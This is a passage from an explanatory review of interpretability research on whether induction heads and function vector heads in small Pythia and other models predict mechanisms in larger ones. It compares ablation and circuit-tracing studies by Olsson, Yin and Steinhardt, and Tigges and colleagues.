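Another experiment provides direct evidence on whether small models are a guide to larger ones. The team had a language model extract patterns from the most influential samples for their smallest model (14 million parameters) and write programs to generate similar text. They then added this synthetic text to the training data of four models.

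| Model | Induction score without synthetic text | With text based on the 14M model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 |

In the largest of these models, text based on the 14M model worked better than text based on the larger model's own influential samples, which raised the score only to 0.521. The same kind of data therefore promotes induction heads across an elevenfold range of model sizes. This is evidence about how the heads form, but it does not show how much of a larger model's in-context learning depends on them. Repetitive text would probably also promote induction heads that use the pointer mechanism. The team also calculated influence scores for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them.

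### Function vector heads as a competing explanation

Large models can pick up a task from a few examples, a form of in-context learning. In the 2022 paper, the evidence that induction heads contribute to this ability in large models comes from observing individual heads. Olsson and colleagues gave their 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "March snake: 0" and "June grape: 1", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One induction head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, compared with the roughly 25% expected if attention were spread evenly across the four categories. The head clearly tracks the pattern, but the team did not remove it to test whether the model needs it.

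In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran the missing ablations on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate.

They used Todd and colleagues' procedure to find function vector heads. One example task is giving opposites, with a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, tall:".

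1. Record each head's average output over many prompts for the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, for example to "hot: small, big: cold, tall:", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace one head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from step 1.
4. Measure how much this raises the model's prediction of the right answer, "short".

A head with a large effect carries information about the task, because the shuffled prompt does not supply that information. Yin and Steinhardt also added up the average outputs of the top 2% of these heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model. On shuffled prompts, this recovered most of the normal accuracy in most of the models, but not in Pythia 2.8B.

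Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores are related, since in most models the top function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing many heads with high induction scores therefore also removes function vector heads, so researchers may attribute the damage to the wrong kind of head.

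Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this with what they call exclusion. When removing induction heads, they kept the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads and compared the damage with that from removing random ones. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average, which keeps the inputs to later layers closer to normal than setting it to zero does. Setting outputs to zero gave similar results.

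Few-shot accuracy was measured on 19 tasks with 100 prompts each. Every prompt contained ten worked examples and one new case. None of these tasks was used to select the function vector heads for the ablations.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but removing function vector heads lowered it further. With exclusion, most of the effect of induction heads disappeared. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing them lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it a lot. The two kinds of head had similar effects in Pythia 70M, and the gap between them widened with model size.

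These ablations let later heads change their attention in response, so the measured effect includes any indirect influence the removed induction heads have through later heads. Few-shot accuracy in the larger trained models therefore seems to depend little on the removed heads, even indirectly. Other induction heads could still have compensated for the loss.

The smallest models allow only a rough comparison because they have so few heads. The top 2% is one head out of 48 in Pythia 70M and about 20 out of 1,024 in Pythia 6.9B.

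### Few-shot accuracy and loss give different answers

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with the measure that Olsson and colleagues use, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. They averaged it over 10,000 texts. The ranking of the two kinds of head changed:

| Model size | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest models | similar for both kinds in Pythia 70M | neither kind clearly worse than random heads, below 160 million parameters |
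| Above 345 million | function vector heads matter more | induction heads matter more |
| Towards 7 billion | gap widens, and induction heads matter about as little as random heads | gap narrows |

The few-shot results refute the common claim that induction heads are the main reason large models can learn a task from examples. This claim extends the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues, which the results do not refute because it is about loss. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling the loss measure "token-loss difference" instead of an in-context learning score, so that readers don't confuse it with few-shot performance.

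The loss results only partly support the hypothesis. In the larger models, induction heads matter more for the loss difference than function vector heads do. But this comparison does not show what share of the total difference comes from either kind of head, and the strongest reading of "the same mechanism" depends on that share. The advantage of induction heads also shrinks as models grow, so extrapolating from small models may overstate how much they matter in larger ones.

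The result for the smallest models is also hard to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' 2022 ablations, in which induction heads clearly mattered. The two teams used different models and different kinds of ablation. Pythia 70M also trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with about 10 billion for the small models in the 2022 paper, so its heads had much longer to change or become redundant. Running both kinds of ablation on one small model throughout training would help explain the disagreement.

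### From induction heads to function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed both kinds of head through eight checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and their scores kept rising until training ended at step 143,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, and it also kept rising.

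Many of the later function vector heads began as induction heads, with high induction scores that fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. Their finding goes beyond the turnover of induction heads that Xu found in three models with a billion active parameters, because it identifies the heads' new role, which matters for few-shot tasks.

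They offer two explanations. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. A model learns the simpler induction mechanism first, and some of those heads then develop into the more useful function vector heads. This fits the one-way change, but it doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had a high induction score.

The second explanation is that these heads combine induction with another mechanism, so their induction scores fall as they take on more functions. In that case, function vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, yet removing them still hurt performance a lot. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation but call it a conjecture. Suppressing induction heads during training would test it. If it is right, function vector heads should then develop late or not at all.

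The dates also weaken step 3 of Argument 6, the assumption that some measurement would show a change of mechanism. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, the in-context learning score stays flat after the phase change, past 130 billion tokens. In Pythia, function vector heads appear during the same stretch of training and become essential for few-shot tasks. The comparison is indirect because the two teams studied different models, but it suggests that an important new mechanism can form without a visible change in the in-context learning score.

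### Tracing circuits in Pythia

Ablating one kind of head at a time does not show how the heads work together. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced whole circuits in six Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They did this at checkpoints throughout 300 billion tokens of training. They also measured performance, without tracing circuits, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used four tasks:

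| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the other person | "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
| Choose a pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Give a later year | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 |
| Make the verb agree | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

For each prompt, they wrote a corrupted version that should produce a different answer. In the first task, for example, Mary hands over the drink instead of John. They then searched for a circuit automatically:

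1. Estimate from gradients how much each connection between heads and MLP layers affects the answer.
2. Keep the connections with the largest effects, and give all the others the values they have on the corrupted prompt.
3. Repeat with more or fewer connections to find the smallest set that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

For example, if the whole model gives "Mary" a logit 4 higher than "John", the circuit alone must keep a difference of at least 3.2. This is a demanding test, because the search keeps at most 5% of the connections and corrupts the rest. A circuit that passes may still be incomplete, because up to a fifth of the performance can come from other parts of the model, and the circuit may leave out components that take over only when others fail.

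Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of training. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On the first task, the models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. All but the 70-million-parameter model ended with about the same performance.

Several kinds of head formed at similar times in models of different sizes:

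| Head | What it does | When it forms |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | continues a repeated sequence | soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor head | after "Thursday", promotes "Friday" | around the same time |
| Name-mover head | copies the right name to the output | between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
| Copy suppression head | makes a word less likely if it has already occurred and the model is about to repeat it | in the same range, at varying speeds |

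Tigges and colleagues suggest that these heads determine how quickly models learn the tasks, since each kind forms just before or as performance improves. Name-mover heads depend on earlier heads to find the right name, so the timing of their formation fits the rival explanation that other composed circuits form in or near the induction window. This timing does not establish how much any of these heads reduces the loss on ordinary text. All Pythia models were trained on the same data with the same batch size, so similar timing across them is weak evidence that larger models work like smaller ones.

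### The same algorithm with different heads

Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia 160M, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost its role near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took it on. Performance stayed stable in both cases.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained 160M model does the first task. It follows the same three steps as GPT-2 small: it detects the repeated name, steers the name movers away from it, and copies the other name. In the 160M model, induction heads detect the repeated name, and copy suppression heads help with the copying by making "John" less likely.

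The team then measured how much each step matters:

importance of a step = effect of removing the heads in that step / effect of removing everything that could do the same job

They calculated this at many checkpoints of models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The values were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. These values did not change sharply when individual heads swapped roles. Unlike the 160M model, the larger models also used duplicate-token heads in the first step, but the rest of the algorithm was largely the same.

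This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist across an 18-fold range of model sizes, and it comes from interventions inside the models rather than from similar learning curves. But the test only measures how much of the smallest model's algorithm the larger models use. It could miss extra steps that only larger models have, and a value of 50% is compatible with many such steps. Tigges and colleagues also did not trace how the induction heads get their keys and queries, so their result does not show whether induction heads themselves work by the same circuit in small and large models.

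The circuits tended to contain more heads and MLP layers in larger models. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.9 for the task with years, 0.72 for both names and verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. With six models, a correlation below about 0.81 is not statistically significant at the 5% level, so the trend is clear only for the task with years. The averages also include early checkpoints, when the models could not yet do the tasks and the circuits mean little. If the trend is real, larger models may divide the same work among more heads, or they may do additional work.

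The findings of Tigges and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Yin and Steinhardt, who also studied Pythia models, because the two teams asked different questions. Tigges and colleagues asked whether models of different sizes do a particular task in the same way, and they conclude that circuits in small models are informative about larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt asked how much one kind of head contributes to a broad ability, and they see their results as evidence against a strong form of that view. Both findings can hold, because a circuit can persist as models grow while its share of the broad ability shrinks.

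The choice of tasks also favours persistence. To compare sizes, Tigges and colleagues needed tasks that small models can do, and adding parameters barely improves performance on these tasks. Training therefore puts little pressure on a larger model to develop a different method. Tigges and colleagues consider it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends. Their results also come from a single family of models, so they don't show whether the similarities would hold between models with different designs or training data.
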